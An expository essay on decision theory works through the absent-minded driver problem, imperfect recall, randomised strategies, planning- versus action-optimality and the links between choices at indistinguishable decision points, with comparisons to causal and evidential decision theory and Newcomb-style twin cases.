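# How an agent should model its own choices at other decision points: logical dependence and causal independence

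## Decision trees, memory and the absent-minded driver

The absent-minded driver is a problem in decision theory about an agent who must choose more than once and cannot tell the occasions apart. Piccione and Rubinstein introduced it in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A man in a bar late at night is planning his drive home. He has to take the highway and leave it at the second exit. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, and if he drives past both he cannot turn back and will spend the night in a motel at the end of the road. When he comes to an intersection, he cannot tell whether it is the first or the second, because he cannot remember whether he has already passed one. He knows this before he sets out.

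Suppose the driver is now at an intersection. He should turn off if it is the second exit and drive on if it is the first, but he doesn't know which it is, and his chance of having reached the second depends on how he behaves at the first. He therefore has to decide what to assume about his choice at the other intersection. He might hold that choice fixed, because turning the wheel now does not change how he would turn it elsewhere. Or he might let the two choices move together, because the same man, looking at the same road and reasoning in the same way, makes both. Anyone who carries out a plan in stages, or whose choices other people try to predict, faces some version of this question. The driver makes a good test case because he has no opponent, luck plays no part, and there are only two places to decide.

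### Trees and memory

Decision theorists draw a problem like this as a decision tree. Each point where the agent chooses or a chance event occurs is a node, each available action is a branch, and each path ends in a payoff, a number for how good that ending is for the agent. The driver's tree has two nodes, one per intersection, with two branches at each (leave or continue), and three endings. It has no chance events, so anything the driver is unsure of on the road is a result of his own choices.

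Theorists represent what the agent knows by grouping decision points into information sets. When he is at one point in a set, he cannot tell it apart from the others. All the points in a set must offer the same actions, since otherwise he could tell them apart by his options. The driver's two intersections belong to a single information set.

Piccione and Rubinstein define an agent's experience at a node as the sequence of information sets he has met and actions he has taken, ending with his current information set. An agent has perfect recall if his experience is the same at any two nodes in the same information set, which means he always remembers what he knew and did earlier in the problem. Otherwise, he has imperfect recall. The driver's experience is "intersection" at the first exit and "intersection, continue, intersection" at the second. Both exits are in the same information set,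 so he has lost something he once knew.

An agent has imperfect recall when it forgets something it once knew. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2024) describes a forgetful shooter taking a penalty kick. She picks left or right before the whistle and picks again right before she kicks the ball, by which time she has forgotten her first pick. Her shot works only if the two picks match. The goalkeeper doesn't know her picks either, but he has perfect recall because he never knew them.

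The shooter still knows, when she makes her later pick, that it is the later one, whereas the driver cannot tell whether he is at an earlier or later decision point. This is absentmindedness, a form of imperfect recall in which one course of events passes through the same information set more than once. The mathematician Harold Kuhn, who distinguished perfect from imperfect recall in 1953, excluded absentminded trees from his definition of a game, and Isbell allowed them in 1957.

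The story can be read without assuming amnesia. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that a driver with a perfect mental picture of every intersection may still fail to work out that he is at the seventeenth. They also recall Isbell's reading, in which the decision maker is an organisation that has to keep its instructions simple for many agents, who share its interests and act on different occasions. Tewolde and colleagues add cases from computing, including an AI agent that its developers first test in simulation and that later acts in the real world without knowing what it did in the test. All these readings require that the agent has no outside aid. The driver could keep count by dropping a pebble in the ashtray at each intersection, but Piccione and Rubinstein rule out such devices by assumption.

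### Pure, mixed and behavioural strategies

A strategy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, at every information set. A pure strategy gives a single action at each set. The driver has one information set, so he has only two pure strategies, "always continue" and "always leave". The plan he would prefer, "continue at the first and leave at the second", is not a strategy because it would require him to act differently at two places he cannot tell apart.

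An agent can randomise a plan in two ways. With a mixed strategy, he picks a pure strategy at random before the problem starts and follows it throughout. With a behavioural strategy, he assigns probabilities to the actions at each information set and makes an independent draw each time he reaches one. In *Behavior Strategies in Finite Games*, an early memorandum on how the two are related, Thompson credits the behavioural notion to Kuhn.

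Under perfect recall, the difference between mixed and behavioural strategies hardly matters. Foo and Schipper (2025) state Kuhn's theorem as follows: a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has a behavioural counterpart that reaches each node of the tree with the same probability. The forgetful shooter shows how this equivalence fails without perfect recall. Her two picks always agree if one coin toss before the game commits her to either "left, left" or "right, right", but they differ half the time if she tosses a new coin at each pick. The single toss helps her only if its result is still available to her at the later pick. Tewolde and colleagues therefore set mixed strategies aside, because such strategies implicitly give the agent a form of memory. Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, likewise treat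 behavioural strategies as the natural ones for forgetful agents.

A mixed strategy cannot give a lone decision maker a higher expected payoff than the best pure strategy in the lottery, because its expected payoff is an average of the pure strategies' payoffs. The driver therefore gains nothing by tossing a coin in the bar, although he can gain by tossing one at each intersection.

### What a fresh coin is worth

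Piccione and Rubinstein give the first exit a payoff of 0, the second exit (home) a payoff of 4, and the motel a payoff of 1. Let p be the probability with which the driver continues whenever he comes to an intersection. The plan then leads to three possible endings:

| Ending | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves at the first exit | 1 − p | 0 |
| Continues once, then leaves | p(1 − p) | 4 |
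| Continues twice | p² | 1 |

Multiplying and adding gives the value of the plan as judged in the bar:

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

"Always leave" (p = 0) is worth 0 and "always continue" (p = 1) is worth 1, so the best pure plan is to continue every time and sleep at the motel. Tossing a fair coin at each exit does better, at 2 − 3/4 = 1.25. The best probability is where the slope, 4 − 6p, is zero, which gives p = 2/3 and a value of 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. The curve bends downward everywhere, so this is its only peak. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 ends up in the disastrous area one night in three, at the motel four nights in nine and at home two nights in nine. His strategy is planning-optimal, meaning it is the best one as judged before the first move, when he settles on a single rule for every decision point.

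The gain from the coin should look odd, because in ordinary decision problems an agent with no opponent to outguess has no reason to randomise. Isbell proved in 1957 that randomising can help such an agent only if there is absentmindedness, and Piccione and Rubinstein reproduce the result as their Proposition 1. Without absentmindedness, no path through the decision tree meets the same information set twice, so the probability of an action at a given set occurs at most once as a factor on any path. If the probabilities at all other sets are held constant, the expected payoff is therefore a constant plus a weighted average, with the probabilities of the actions at that set as the weights. Moving all the weight onto the action with the highest term cannot lower this average. Repeating the step at each information set in turn gives a pure strategy at least as good as the original behavioural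 one. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) gives the modern wording, a lemma that a single-player game without absentmindedness has a pure optimal strategy.

This argument does not apply to the driver because he reaches the motel with probability p² and home with probability p(1 − p). His expected payoff is therefore quadratic in p and, unlike a linear payoff, can peak between p = 0 and p = 1.

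The converse half of Proposition 1 is that, for any tree with absentmindedness, some payoffs make randomising strictly better than every pure strategy. The proof assigns 1 to an ending that the agent can reach only by taking two different actions at the same information set, and 0 to all other endings. No pure strategy reaches that ending, but any strategy that gives every action some probability sometimes does. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) uses a simplified example of this kind, in which the driver gains 1 from the second exit and nothing otherwise. Both of his pure strategies yield 0, and his expected payoff, p(1 − p), is highest at 1/4, when he tosses a fair coin. Many other payoffs do not reward randomising. If the motel were worth 4 and home worth 1, for example, the original driver would do best to continue every time.

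### Why the plan seems to fail on the road

The driver without a coin settles in the bar on "always continue", which is worth 1. When he comes to an intersection, he reviews his plan. A driver who always continues passes both exits on every trip, so he assigns probability 1/2 to being at each. If he turns off now, he expects ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. If he keeps to the plan, he gets 1, so apparently he should turn off.

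Yet nothing has happened since he left the bar that could justify changing his mind. He wants what he wanted before, and he knew all along that he would come to an intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein stress that this case differs from familiar failures to follow a plan, in which a person's preferences change or he learns something new about the world. They trace the puzzle to a conflict between two principles that both seem harmless. One is that an agent who has chosen an optimal plan need not check it again unless his information or preferences change. The other is that an agent should, whenever he makes a choice, maximise his expected payoff given his beliefs at that time.

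The driver's expected payoff of 2 combines an old choice that follows the plan with a new choice that breaks it. He gets his probability of 1/2 by assuming that he continued at the first intersection if he has already been through it, yet he is considering leaving at this one. Suppose he thinks instead that whatever persuades him to leave here would have persuaded him at the first exit too. Then he must be at the first exit now, and he ought to continue. But if he continues for that reason, he would have done so before as well, and the probability returns to 1/2. Piccione and Rubinstein note that the reasoning has become circular. In practice, a driver who acted on the argument for leaving at every intersection would turn off at the first exit every night and collect 0, not the 2 he expects.

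Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) deny that there is a paradox here. *The Absent-Minded Driver* argues that the considerations at the planning and action stages differ but are not inconsistent. Their analysis and its rivals differ on whether the choice at the other exit stays fixed when the driver reconsiders his choice at this one. Allowing him to toss coins does not resolve that disagreement.

### Which exit is this?

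A driver who tosses coins needs a more general belief about where he is. Philosophers call this a self-locating belief, a belief about which decision point one is at, as distinct from a belief about how the world goes. Piccione and Rubinstein base theirs on frequencies. Let q be the probability with which the driver in fact continues at an intersection, and imagine that he makes the same trip again and again. Every trip brings him to the first exit, and a share q of the trips brings him to the second as well. On average, then, each trip contains 1 + q arrivals at an intersection, one of them at the first exit. The long-run share of arrivals that are at the first exit is

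1/(1 + q).

At the planning optimum, q = 2/3, this is 3/5. In 300 trips the driver reaches the first exit 300 times and the second about 200 times, so about 300 of his 500 arrivals are at the first. If he always continues, the formula gives 1/2, as in the pure version. As q falls towards 0, the result rises towards 1, because he rarely reaches the second exit.

The formula divides the chance of reaching this point by the sum of the chances of reaching each point in the information set. It resembles Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, but Piccione and Rubinstein warn that the two are similar only in notation. The denominator in Bayes' rule is the probability of a single event, so it cannot exceed 1. Here it is 1 + q, because the driver can reach both exits on the same trip. Piccione and Rubinstein accept that another way of forming the belief is also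 reasonable, and the choice between the two affects what the driver should do.

The variable q stands for the driver's belief about how he drives, while p stands for the probability he is now choosing. In the bar, the two are the same by definition. At the intersection, we have to decide whether p can change while q stays fixed.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

Philosophers had debated a closely related question for decades before the absent-minded driver problem appeared. To calculate an act's expected utility, one multiplies the utility of the outcome in each possible state of the world by the probability of that state *if* one performs the act, then adds the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Decision Theory* explains that much depends on whether this "if" is read evidentially or causally.

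According to evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should judge an act by what they should expect given that they perform it. The expected utility of an act A is the sum of P(S | A) × u(A and S) over all states S, where P(S | A) is the ordinary conditional probability of S given A. Richard Jeffrey gave the theory its standard form in the 1960s. Allan Gibbard and William Harper later described the quantity that EDT maximises as news-value, because the best act is the one the agent would be gladdest to learn they were about to perform. In EDT, a connection between an act and a state counts whether or not the act causes the state. Similarly, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will also land heads, though the first toss has no influence on the second.

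Causal decision theory (CDT) says that an act should be judged by what it would bring about. Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1972 that the agent use the probability of the conditional "if I were to do A, then S would obtain", with the "if" read causally, and Gibbard and Harper developed the idea in print in 1978. In David Lewis's version, the agent lists the hypotheses K about how the things he cares about depend causally on what he does, and sums P(K) × u(K and A) over these hypotheses. The weights P(K) are the same for every act under comparison, so an act gets no credit for merely being a sign of a good state.

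Usually the two theories agree. Studying raises the chance of passing an exam on either reading. The case that pulls them apart most cleanly is a prisoner's dilemma between exact twins, which Robert Nozick described in 1969. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, supplies convenient payoffs. Two people in separate rooms may each take a thousand dollars or decline it. If one of them declines, the other receives a million. For one player the payoffs are:

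| | Twin declines | Twin takes |
|---|---|---|
| I decline | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| I take | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The choices are causally independent, so if an outside intervention changed one, the other would stay the same. But the players think exactly alike, and both know it. An agent who follows EDT reasons that if she declines, her twin almost certainly declines too and she gets a million dollars, whereas if she takes the thousand, her twin almost certainly does the same and she gets only that. So she declines. An agent who follows CDT assigns the same probability x to her twin's declining whatever she does herself. Declining is then worth x million dollars and taking is worth a thousand dollars more, so she takes. Joyce (2016), in *Causal decision theory*, bases the standard case for taking on dominance, meaning that taking leaves her better off whatever her twin does, and on the fact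 that her choice doesn't affect her twin's.

Lewis held that taking the thousand is rational no matter how alike the two players are or how certain they are that they will decide alike. He granted that people who decline will probably get their millions, but denied that this was a reason to decline. He also showed that the theories can disagree even when the players are far from exact twins. Let a be the probability that the other player declines given that I decline, and b the probability that the other takes given that I take. Under EDT, declining is worth a million times a, and taking is worth a thousand plus a million times (1 − b). Declining therefore comes out ahead when the average of a and b exceeds 0.5005, which is barely better than chance.

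Lewis's title refers to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already put a million dollars in a closed box if it forecast that the agent will turn down a further thousand, and has otherwise left the box empty. Lewis argues that the other prisoner plays the same role as the predictor. One good way to forecast a person's choice is to watch what a replica of her does in a replica of her situation, and a like-minded partner is a rough replica.

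The driver's choices at the two exits are related much as these twins' choices are, with one complication. The twins choose side by side, and each is certain to face the choice, but the driver reaches the second exit only if he drives past the first. Leaving at the first exit therefore affects whether he gets to the second, though not what he would do there. And because he cannot tell which exit he is at, his belief about what he does at the other one affects both the payoff he expects from driving on and the probability 1/(1 + q) that he is at the first exit.

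## Four ways in which two choices by one agent can be tied

The driver needs a reason for his belief about what he does at the other intersection. Aumann, Hart and Perry base their analysis on two claims, which Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) quote in *The Absent-Minded Driver’s Paradox*, a reply to their critics. The first is that when the driver is at one intersection, he can determine his action only there. The second is that he knows that "whatever reasoning obtains at one must obtain also at the other". On this view, he can infer his choice at the other intersection from his choice at this one, even though he has no control over it.

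Both claims can be true, because two choices may be tied for several reasons, and not all of them give the agent control. One choice may cause the other. Both may carry out an earlier plan. The agent may lack the information to treat the two points differently. Or both choices may be outputs of one procedure given the same input. We can tell which reason applies by imagining that something outside the agent changes the first choice, such as a passenger grabbing the steering wheel, and asking what would happen to the second.

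### What an outside hand would change

Suppose the driver keeps a coin on the dashboard. At each exit he drives on if it shows heads and leaves if it shows tails, and whenever he drives on he turns it over. A reader of the blog The Big Questions described this trick in a 2010 comment on a post titled *The Absent-Minded Driver*. If the coin is equally likely to start on either side, the driver gets home half the time, compared with a quarter of the time if he tosses a fair coin at each exit. With Piccione and Rubinstein's payoffs, the trick has an expected payoff of 2. Here one choice causes the other, because the driver sees tails at the second exit as a result of turning the coin over at the first. If the passenger turns it back to heads between the exits, the driver passes the second exit too and ends up at the motel. The reader calls the coin a "probabilistic memory", and Piccione and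 Rubinstein's ban on outside aids excludes it along with the pebble in the ashtray.

An order also connects two choices causally. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine an officer who can see a battlefield and can tell the artillery officer whether to open fire, but cannot describe the enemy's position to him. If someone alters the order, the artillery officer acts differently, though he knows no more about the enemy than before.

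A plan connects choices in another way, as a common cause of acts that have no influence on each other. Suppose the driver wrote "leave" on a card in the bar and obeys the card at every intersection. If a passenger holds the wheel straight at the first exit, the card is unchanged, so the driver leaves at the second exit instead and gets home. To change both choices, someone would have to swap the card before the driver set out.

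Isbell's reading of the forgetful agent as an organisation, which Piccione and Rubinstein recount, fits this pattern. The organisation's strategy is the full set of instructions it sends its members. Every member may have an excellent memory, but the organisation has imperfect recall because it must keep its instructions simple or because its members have trouble communicating. For example, a haulage firm might be able to give only one standing order to the dispatchers at all its depots. If a customer bribes one dispatcher to ignore the order, the others still follow it. They act alike because they received the same order, and they would do so even if they reasoned quite differently.

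Missing information has a weaker effect, because it limits the rules the driver can follow but does not connect his acts. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) describes a car that leaves the road with probability 1/2 at each of two intersections, carrying a passenger who has no control over it and cannot tell the intersections apart. If somebody forced this car to go on at the first intersection, it would still leave at the second with probability 1/2. If each intersection had a sign, a driver who could read it would know where he was, and he might or might not act differently at the two.

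Suppose the driver has no card and works out the problem anew each time. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a program that takes the three payoffs as input and returns a lottery between leaving and continuing. The driver runs it at each intersection, and because both runs receive the same payoffs, they return the same lottery. A passenger who overrides the result of one run has no effect on the other, and there is no card to swap. The outputs agree only because they come from the same calculation, just as two calculators that multiply 17 by 23 both show 391. This is logical dependence, though the example leaves open what counts as the same procedure in cases less clear-cut than a program. The dependence holds whichever run comes first. If the driver is at the second exit, his present choice cannot affect the one he made at the first, but he can infer the earlier choice from it. A commenter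 on Wei Dai's post *The Absent-Minded Driver*, on the forum LessWrong, remarks that this requires no time loop, "just a logical dependency".

Piccione and Rubinstein then add a key that replaces the program with a different one for all later intersections. Pressing that key at the first exit would change the choice at the second, so the two choices would no longer be causally independent.

A plan and a procedure are easy to confuse because both can lead to the same behavior. Wei Dai suggests that the driver could remember the planning-optimal decision or recompute it at each intersection. Either way, he continues with probability 2/3. But if somebody swaps the card in his pocket, a driver who relies on the card will behave differently at both intersections, while a driver who recomputes will not, because he never looks at it.

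### From a poor memory to equal choices

Writers on the driver often infer from his poor memory alone that he does the same thing at both exits. Aumann and colleagues reason this way about their passenger, who can buy a lottery ticket at each intersection. Because he cannot tell the intersections apart, they infer that if he buys at one, he buys at every one the car goes through. *Absent-Minded Driver and Self-Locating Probabilities* (dadadarren, 2021) restates their claim about the driver's reasoning as the claim that he makes an identical decision at the other exit. Going from the same reasoning to an identical decision requires further assumptions.

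The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, states most of them. His driver chooses a coin with some bias and tosses it to decide whether to leave. Schwarz argues that if she selects a certain bias at the first exit she will select it again at the second, since the reasoning and evidence that led her to it will still be available. He adds two provisos: she cannot randomise her selection of the coin, and she is in no danger of "cognitive mishaps". Set out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

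1. The driver has the same information at both exits.
2. His choice depends only on his information and his reasoning.
3. His reasoning does not change between the exits.
4. He makes no slips in thinking or acting.
5. Therefore, he makes the same choice at both exits.

The conclusion follows, but a poor memory does not guarantee even the first premise. Suppose the radio plays a waltz as the driver nears one exit and a tango as he nears the other, and he has no idea which comes first. The music gives him something different to react to at each exit, though he can't use it to work out where he is. If he leaves when he hears a tango and drives on when he hears a waltz, he acts differently at the two exits, and if the two orders are equally likely, he gets home half the time. Schwarz (2015) excludes such cases in *Lost memories and useless coins* by stipulating that the driver has the same beliefs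 at every exit. A post on his website, *Absentmindedness and persistent instability*, makes the stronger stipulation that the driver is in exactly the same subjective state at both.

**Independent coins.** A fresh toss at each exit violates the second premise, because the result of a toss is neither information the driver had when he chose nor part of his reasoning. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 follows the same rule at both exits, yet on a third of the nights when he reaches the second exit, he leaves there after driving past the first. He gets home only on those nights, so a coin can help him only because his poor memory does not guarantee that he acts the same way at both exits.

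Wei Dai's post represents the trip as a short program that calls one function at both exits and gives it a separate random string each time. Because the inputs differ, the acts can differ too. If the driver instead took his random numbers from a printed table and opened it at the same page on each visit, he would do the same thing twice and never get home. When the tosses are independent, the argument can at most show that the driver uses equal probabilities at both exits. This requires counting the probability as his choice and the toss as something that happens afterwards.

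**Options that are equally good.** The driver may not even choose the same probability at both exits if her reasons don't favor one option. Schwarz observes in his 2008 draft that a driver who is sure she continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit expects the same payoff, 8/5, from every option at this one. She should therefore expect to be indifferent at the other exit too, and he asks how she can then be certain that she chooses 2/3 there. If she always takes the option she thought of first, we can count that habit as part of her reasoning, and the argument still works as long as she thinks of the options in the same order at both exits. But if she picks on a whim, she may pick differently at the other exit.

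The passenger's lottery ticket costs $30 and pays $100 if the car passes both intersections. When he is at an intersection, he gives this a probability of 1/3, so buying is strictly better than not buying, whatever he does at the other intersection. Because his reasons favour buying each time, it is much safer to infer that he buys twice than that an indifferent driver picks the same coin twice.

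**A change of mind.** The driver might reconsider on the road. In the comments on dadadarren's essay, a reader, JBlack, argues that a driver who adopts a new strategy on the road must be assuming that he had already changed his mind before the first exit. dadadarren replies that the driver can do the calculation on the road without having made any plan, so it need not be a change of mind. But they agree that an argument available at one intersection is available at all of them. A driver persuaded by such an argument will therefore act on it at the first exit too, so this case does not undermine the third premise.

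The trouble comes from changes in the driver between the exits. He may grow bolder or more tired as the night goes on, and weigh the same evidence differently. He must not recognise any sign of the change, because if he remembered changing his mind since the last intersection, he would know he was at the second. Memory loss allows such an unnoticed change, so anyone who wants to exclude it has to say so when describing the case.

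**Deliberation that stops at different points.** In a note to the 2015 paper, Schwarz says that the process of deliberation can decorrelate the driver's choices at the two exits. He doesn't discuss what form that process takes, but the reasoning in his website post suggests one possibility. The driver there faces the same loop as the driver without a coin. If she decides to leave, she can infer that she is at the first exit, where she ought to continue, but deciding to continue revives the case for leaving. Suppose she goes round this loop until she runs out of time. If she notices one exit a second sooner than the other, she may stop on "leave" at one and on "continue" at the other, even though her evidence and method are the same. But once she takes this possibility seriously, deciding to leave no longer proves that she is at the first exit, so the reasoning behind the loop is weaker.

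The calculations in the 2015 paper exclude such outcomes by assuming what Schwarz calls uniformity, which means that the driver gives zero probability to choosing differently at the two exits. This assumption adds substantially to the story's premise that the driver has a bad memory.

**Slips.** A driver who means to do the same thing twice may still turn the wheel by accident or miscalculate. Such mistakes can help him because they have the same effect as a heavily biased coin. If he always means to continue but turns off by mistake one time in ten, independently at each exit, his expected payoff is 4 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.81 = 1.17, compared with 1 if he never slips.

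Memory loss prevents the driver from planning to act differently at the two exits, but whether he acts the same way at both also depends on how he reasons, what else influences him and how reliably he carries out his decisions.

### A rule of the model and a fact about the driver

In the formal model, the driver's choices at the two exits are equal by definition, because a rule that treats the exits differently does not count as a strategy. This convention restricts what the agent may plan. It does not show that a forgetful driver would in fact behave the same way at both exits.

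Piccione and Rubinstein relax the convention in one version of the multiselves approach, which treats the driver as several selves with the same goals, each taking the others' choices as given. This version requires the driver to randomise identically at every point in an information set only in equilibrium, when no self can do better by changing its own choice. If he deviates during a trip, he may use different probabilities at two points in the same information set.

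Gilboa rejects the convention's use for the driver. In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* (1997), he argues that an information set should never contain two decision points on the same path. He treats the driver as two agents who are equally likely to go first. One equilibrium of their game is symmetric and matches the driver's optimal strategy. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that there is also an asymmetric equilibrium, in which one agent always leaves and the other always continues. Its expected payoff is 2, which the original driver cannot reach. Each agent knows as little about his position on the road as the driver does, but the two can behave differently because the game allows each to have his own strategy. The driver could imitate them only if something distinguished one visit from the other, such as the coin he turns over, which also gives an expected payoff of 2.

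An information set also doesn't show whether the driver remembers his plan. According to Piccione and Rubinstein, this is why Halpern proposed a richer model in 1997, with a language for describing what a decision maker knows about the strategy in use. The driver's memory affects how his choices are connected, because if he has forgotten what he decided in the bar, he can't follow that decision and has to rely on reaching the same answer again. In Isbell's organisation, "one action per information set" means that headquarters issues one instruction for a whole group of occasions, which it can do without knowing anything about how its members think.

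### The same reasoning without a bad memory

Two choices can be logically dependent even when nobody has forgotten anything. The twins in the prisoner's dilemma sit in separate rooms, and each may know which room she is in and remember her whole life, but their choices match because they think alike. JBlack applies the same idea to the road by replacing the driver with several nearly identical people, one for each intersection, who are good at decision problems and know that they all reason in the same way. They are assigned to intersections at random. Each chooses a probability that the car should go on if it gets that far, and all receive the payoff for where it ends up. They have forgotten nothing, and don't know their positions because nobody has told them. JBlack says the mathematics is the same as for the driver and that the group's task reduces to finding the best common probability.

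An agent can have the same relation to an accurate model of herself. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem forecasts her choice by running a replica of her. She has never been in the replica's place, so she hasn't forgotten anything. Forcing her to take the extra thousand dollars would not change the forecast. But if nobody interferes, her choice matches the replica's as long as both run the same procedure on the same input. If the replica is only approximate, the two choices will probably match, but they might not.

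Schwarz's draft similarly describes a driver who is certain that whatever she chooses now she would also choose at any other intersection. He compares this to Newcomb's problem with a perfectly reliable predictor, and adds that twins could easily provide such reliability. He says her choice at the other intersection depends probabilistically, but not causally, on her current one. That description would also fit two dispatchers who follow the same standing order, since an observer who sees what one does can predict what the other will do. But a shared order can make people act alike even when they reason differently, whereas twins don't need an order to act alike.

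The table compares the main cases. An entry of "yes" in the last column assumes that nobody slips or picks on a whim.

| Case | One choice causes the other | Both follow an earlier plan | The agent cannot tell the points apart | Same procedure, same input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver turns over a coin as he drives on | Yes | Yes | In part: heads means the first exit | No: the coin shows different sides |
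| Driver obeys a card from the bar | No | Yes | Yes | Only in reading the card |
| Driver works out the answer afresh | No | No | Yes | Yes, if his information and reasoning are the same |
| Driver tosses a new coin at each exit | No | If he chose the coin in the bar | Yes | Same probabilities, separate tosses |
| Isbell's organisation | No | Yes | The instructions do not separate them | Not necessarily |
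| Twins in separate rooms | No | No | No | Yes |
| Agent and an accurate model of her | No | No | Not necessarily | Yes |

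## Holding the choice at the other node fixed

A driver who decides afresh at each exit can infer his choice at the other exit from his choice at this one, but he cannot change it. Aumann, Hart and Perry base a test for strategies on these two facts. The driver holds his choice at the other exit fixed, finds the best choice at this one, and checks that the two match, since the same reasoning produces both. A strategy that passes is action-optimal, meaning that following it at one decision point is best given that the agent follows it at all the others.

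### The value of one choice

Let p be the probability that the driver continues at this exit, and q the probability that he continues at the other. He assigns probability 1/(1 + q) to being at the first exit and q/(1 + q) to being at the second.

If he is at the first exit and drives on, he will come to the second, where he expects 4(1 − q) + q = 4 − 3q. He drives on with probability p and gets 0 otherwise, so his choice is worth p(4 − 3q). If he is at the second exit, his choice is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. Weighting the two cases by his beliefs gives

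[p(4 − 3q) + q(4 − 3p)]/(1 + q) = (4p + 4q − 6pq)/(1 + q).

In his 2008 draft, Schwarz derives the same formula in different letters and credits it to Aumann and his co-authors. Because q is fixed, the value is a straight line in p, with slope

(4 − 6q)/(1 + q).

The slope changes sign at q = 2/3. The driver should continue for certain when it is positive and leave for certain when it is negative.

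| Probability of continuing at the other exit (q) | Slope | Best choice at this exit | Value of the best choice | Value of using q here too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | Continue | 4 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | Continue | 2 | 5/3 |
| 2/3 | 0 | Any | 8/5 | 8/5 |
| 1 | −1 | Leave | 2 | 1 |

Using q here as well is optimal for the driver only when q = 2/3. So the only stable point is p = q = 2/3, which is the strategy he chose in the bar.

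The driver's valuation does change on the road, from 4/3 in the bar to 8/5 at an exit. Piccione and Rubinstein report Grove and Halpern's observation that the driver would accept 4/3 as a fair price for calling off the trip before he leaves, but would refuse it at the first exit he comes to. The 4/3 is an average over trips, while the 8/5 is an average over arrivals at an exit. Three in five arrivals are at the first exit, where the average payoff to come is 4/3, and two in five are at the second, where it is 2, which makes 8/5 overall. Trips that get past the first exit have higher payoffs on average and are counted twice, which raises the valuation to 8/5 even though the strategy still averages 4/3 per trip.

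### Why the plan passes

Suppose the driver could tell the exits apart and continued with probability r at the first and s at the second. His plan would be worth 4r − 3rs. A small increase in r would raise that value by 4 − 3s per unit, and a small increase in s would lower it by 3r per unit. But the actual driver, planning in the bar, can only raise both together. If both equal q, raising them together changes the plan's value by (4 − 3q) − 3q = 4 − 6q per unit, which is the slope of the planning value.

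On the road, the driver considers changing only his choice at the exit he has reached. Slightly raising the probability of continuing there gains him 4 − 3q per unit of probability if it is the first exit and loses him 3 per unit if it is the second. Weighted by his beliefs about which exit he is at, the total is again 4 − 6q, now divided by 1 + q. The divisor is the average number of exits he reaches per trip, which is always positive, so it doesn't affect the sign. A small change at one exit therefore looks worthwhile exactly when the same change to the whole plan would be. At the best plan, neither change is worthwhile, so he has no reason to depart from it.

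The match depends on how he forms his beliefs. Piccione and Rubinstein also describe a rule they call Z-consistency, which splits the probability of each complete trip equally among the exits on that trip. For a driver who continues with probability 2/3, this puts the probability of being at the first exit at 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, compared with 3/5 under the frequency rule. Continuing is then worth 5/3 and leaving 4/3, so the plan fails the test. Piccione and Rubinstein have no firm view on which rule is right, but they show that in one problem an agent who uses Z-consistency will repeatedly accept a bet that loses him money on average.

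With frequency beliefs, the result extends well beyond the driver problem. By Proposition 3 in their original paper, every planning-optimal strategy passes the single-choice test at every information set the agent reaches. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at one of these sets the agent would gain by switching from an action his strategy sometimes uses to another action, with everything else fixed. Consider a new plan that moves a tiny probability ε from the old action to the new one throughout that set. An absentminded agent may reach the set twice, but the chance that the shift alters both of his acts is of the order of ε², negligible when ε is small. The change in expected payoff is therefore approximately the sum of the gains from changing one act at a time, each weighted by the probability of reaching that point. The agent's beliefs use the same weights, so the new plan would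 beat the old one, contradicting the assumption that the old plan was optimal.

The proposition assumes that each decision point belongs to exactly one information set. This would fail for a driver who knows where he is at the first exit but, at the second, cannot tell which exit he has reached. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* relaxes the assumption and constructs a problem in which a planning-optimal strategy is not action-optimal.

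### Several selves with one goal

Economists had split a person into separate decision makers long before anyone applied the idea to the driver. Robert Strotz did so in the 1950s for people whose preferences change over time. In his analysis, each self decides at its own point and cannot control later selves. Kuhn's agent form of a game, from 1953, assigns each information set to a separate player who has the original player's payoffs.

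Kuhn's device doesn't split the driver into separate selves, because he has only one information set. Piccione and Rubinstein therefore assign a separate self to each visit to that set in their version of the multiselves approach. Aumann and his co-authors defend the resulting test.

Gilboa's two agents, who are equally likely to go first, make the separation literal. If one continues with probability p and the other with probability q, their common expected payoff is the average of 4p − 3pq and 4q − 3pq, which is

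2p + 2q − 3pq.

This is half the numerator of the driver's formula. An agent is called on to act with probability (1 + q)/2, and if he is not called, the trip has ended at the first exit and pays 0. Dividing by (1 + q)/2 therefore gives his expected payoff once he is called, which is the driver's formula. By the ordinary rule for conditional probability, an agent who is called went first with probability 1/(1 + q). So the formulation in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* yields the frequency belief without any absentmindedness.

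In the asymmetric equilibrium worth 2, one agent always continues, the other always leaves, and each does the best he can given the other's choice. The driver's test excludes this pair only because he must also satisfy p = q. So he can't recover the plan just by holding the other choice fixed; he must also assume that he reasons the same way at both exits.

Lipman (1997), in *More Absentmindedness*, tries to reconcile several of the responses to the driver example, and later writers credit him with pointing out that Gilboa's approach and action-optimality agree in substance. Piccione and Rubinstein do not accept that the two-agent game is the one correct formulation. By definition, it excludes the possibility that made the example puzzling, which is that the driver controls his action at a later intersection. They also doubt that a driver would think of himself as two people, equally likely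 to move first, each taking the other's choice as given.

### Why the assumption is harmless with perfect recall

An agent who remembers everything can safely hold his other choices fixed when he evaluates one choice. His strategy is optimal if, at every information set, he could not do better by changing only his action there. Game theorists call this the one-deviation property.

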